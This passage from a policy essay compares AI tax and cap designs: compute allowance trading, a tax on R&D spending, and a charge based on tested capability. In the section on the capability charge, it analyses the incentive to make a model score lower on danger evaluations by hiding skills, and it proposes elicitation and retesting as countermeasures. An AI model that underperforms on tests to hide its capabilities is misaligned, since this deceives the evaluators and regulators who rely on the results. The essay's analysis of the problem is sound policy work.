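Bornstein and Bedi propose a system modeled on carbon markets. Each large AI company would receive free annual allowances for the power it uses on inference, and could save them or trade them with other companies. A company's allocation would be

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses, the benchmark is a target for watts per FLOP, and the assistance factor lets the government favor some companies, such as those that use clean energy. A company that needs less power than the benchmark can sell its leftover allowances. Bornstein and Bedi hope this would reduce emissions and give small, efficient companies a new source of income.

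They show in a simple model that trading reduces the use of compute. A company weighs the diminishing benefit of more FLOP against a cost c per FLOP. An allowance price p adds to that cost even for a company with allowances to spare, because it could have sold them. In one version of the model, use is proportional to 1/√c without trading and 1/√(c + p) with it, so an allowance price equal to the cost of compute cuts use by 29 percent.

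That result treats each company's allocation as fixed. Under the proposed formula, a company that uses more FLOP can receive more allowances, which weakens its reason to cut back. The benchmark also rewards using less power per FLOP, which a company can do by buying better chips without reducing its FLOP.

Bornstein and Bedi leave training uncapped because they think a cap would harm leading research. Their system therefore isn't designed to reduce danger from more capable models, and by making inference scarcer it could encourage developers to train more. A government could instead cap training FLOP and let developers trade allowances. It would then know the total amount of training in advance, which a tax can't guarantee. But if methods improved threefold a year, the cap would have to shrink by two-thirds every year to hold effective compute steady. Letting developers save allowances would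 also be risky, since one could accumulate several years' worth for a single very large run.

### Taxing the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulators should focus on the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of on individual models. Some risks depend on what a company does as a whole, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending on AI research and development as one way to decide which companies to cover.

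They propose this for regulation, but a legislature could also tax that spending. The base would include experiments, salaries, data and payments for a teacher's answers, so a developer could not reduce its tax simply by replacing compute with researchers. The base would also be large. A 1 percent tax on the $9 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2025 would have raised $90 million, even without taxing salaries.

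A developer would have a reason to describe research as something else, such as customer support. In the United States, companies also have a reason to do the opposite, because they can claim tax credits for research, and the tax office could compare what a company reports for each purpose. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might also split into specialized firms to escape taxes aimed at AI companies. A legislature can limit this by counting a whole corporate group together, as SB 53 does for its $500 million revenue threshold.

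The tax would depend little on how dangerous any particular model is, though. Two companies with equal budgets would pay the same even if one spent half of it on safety. A deduction for safety work would help, but companies would then classify more of their work as safety. Inference for customers would remain untaxed, because it isn't research.

### Charging for tested capability

A tax based on what a model can do would, in principle, close all of these routes. Developers would pay the same for an efficiently trained model, a distilled student and a model that relies on long inference if tests showed them to be equally dangerous. The tests would have to allow as much inference as a serious attacker could afford.

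Such a charge rewards developers for doing badly on the tests. If each point on the earlier danger scale costs $100 million, a developer saves $100 million by lowering its model's score from 4 to 3, whether it removes a dangerous skill or only hides it. The AI Act's appeal process already creates a milder version of this incentive, because developers can use benchmark results to argue that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission requires developers to supply the evidence, and it doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a capable model.

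Independent testers with full access to a model could make its skills harder to hide, for example by fine-tuning it to bring out ones it doesn't show. The tax office could also test models again after release and punish developers that had hidden skills. If later tests caught one case in four, the total payment from a developer that was caught would have to exceed $400 million to outweigh a saving of $100 million. Faivre and Cen raise the same concern about lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, since companies might satisfy the formal test while changing little about the underlying risk.

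A charge based on tests also comes after the model exists, which is too late if training it was dangerous. Faivre and Cen recommend taxing an activity early when its harm is hard to reverse. A government could combine a compute levy with tests by collecting the levy before training and refunding part of it if the model later proves less dangerous than expected from its compute. The developer would still gain from hiding the model's skills, but the government would already have the money.

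Bornstein and Bedi mention a similar deposit whose refund depends on events instead of tests. A company would pay before developing a model and get the money back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. A careful developer would lose very little. But a developer could also get the refund if its model caused harm that nobody traced back to it, and no deposit that a company could afford would cover the damage from a catastrophe.
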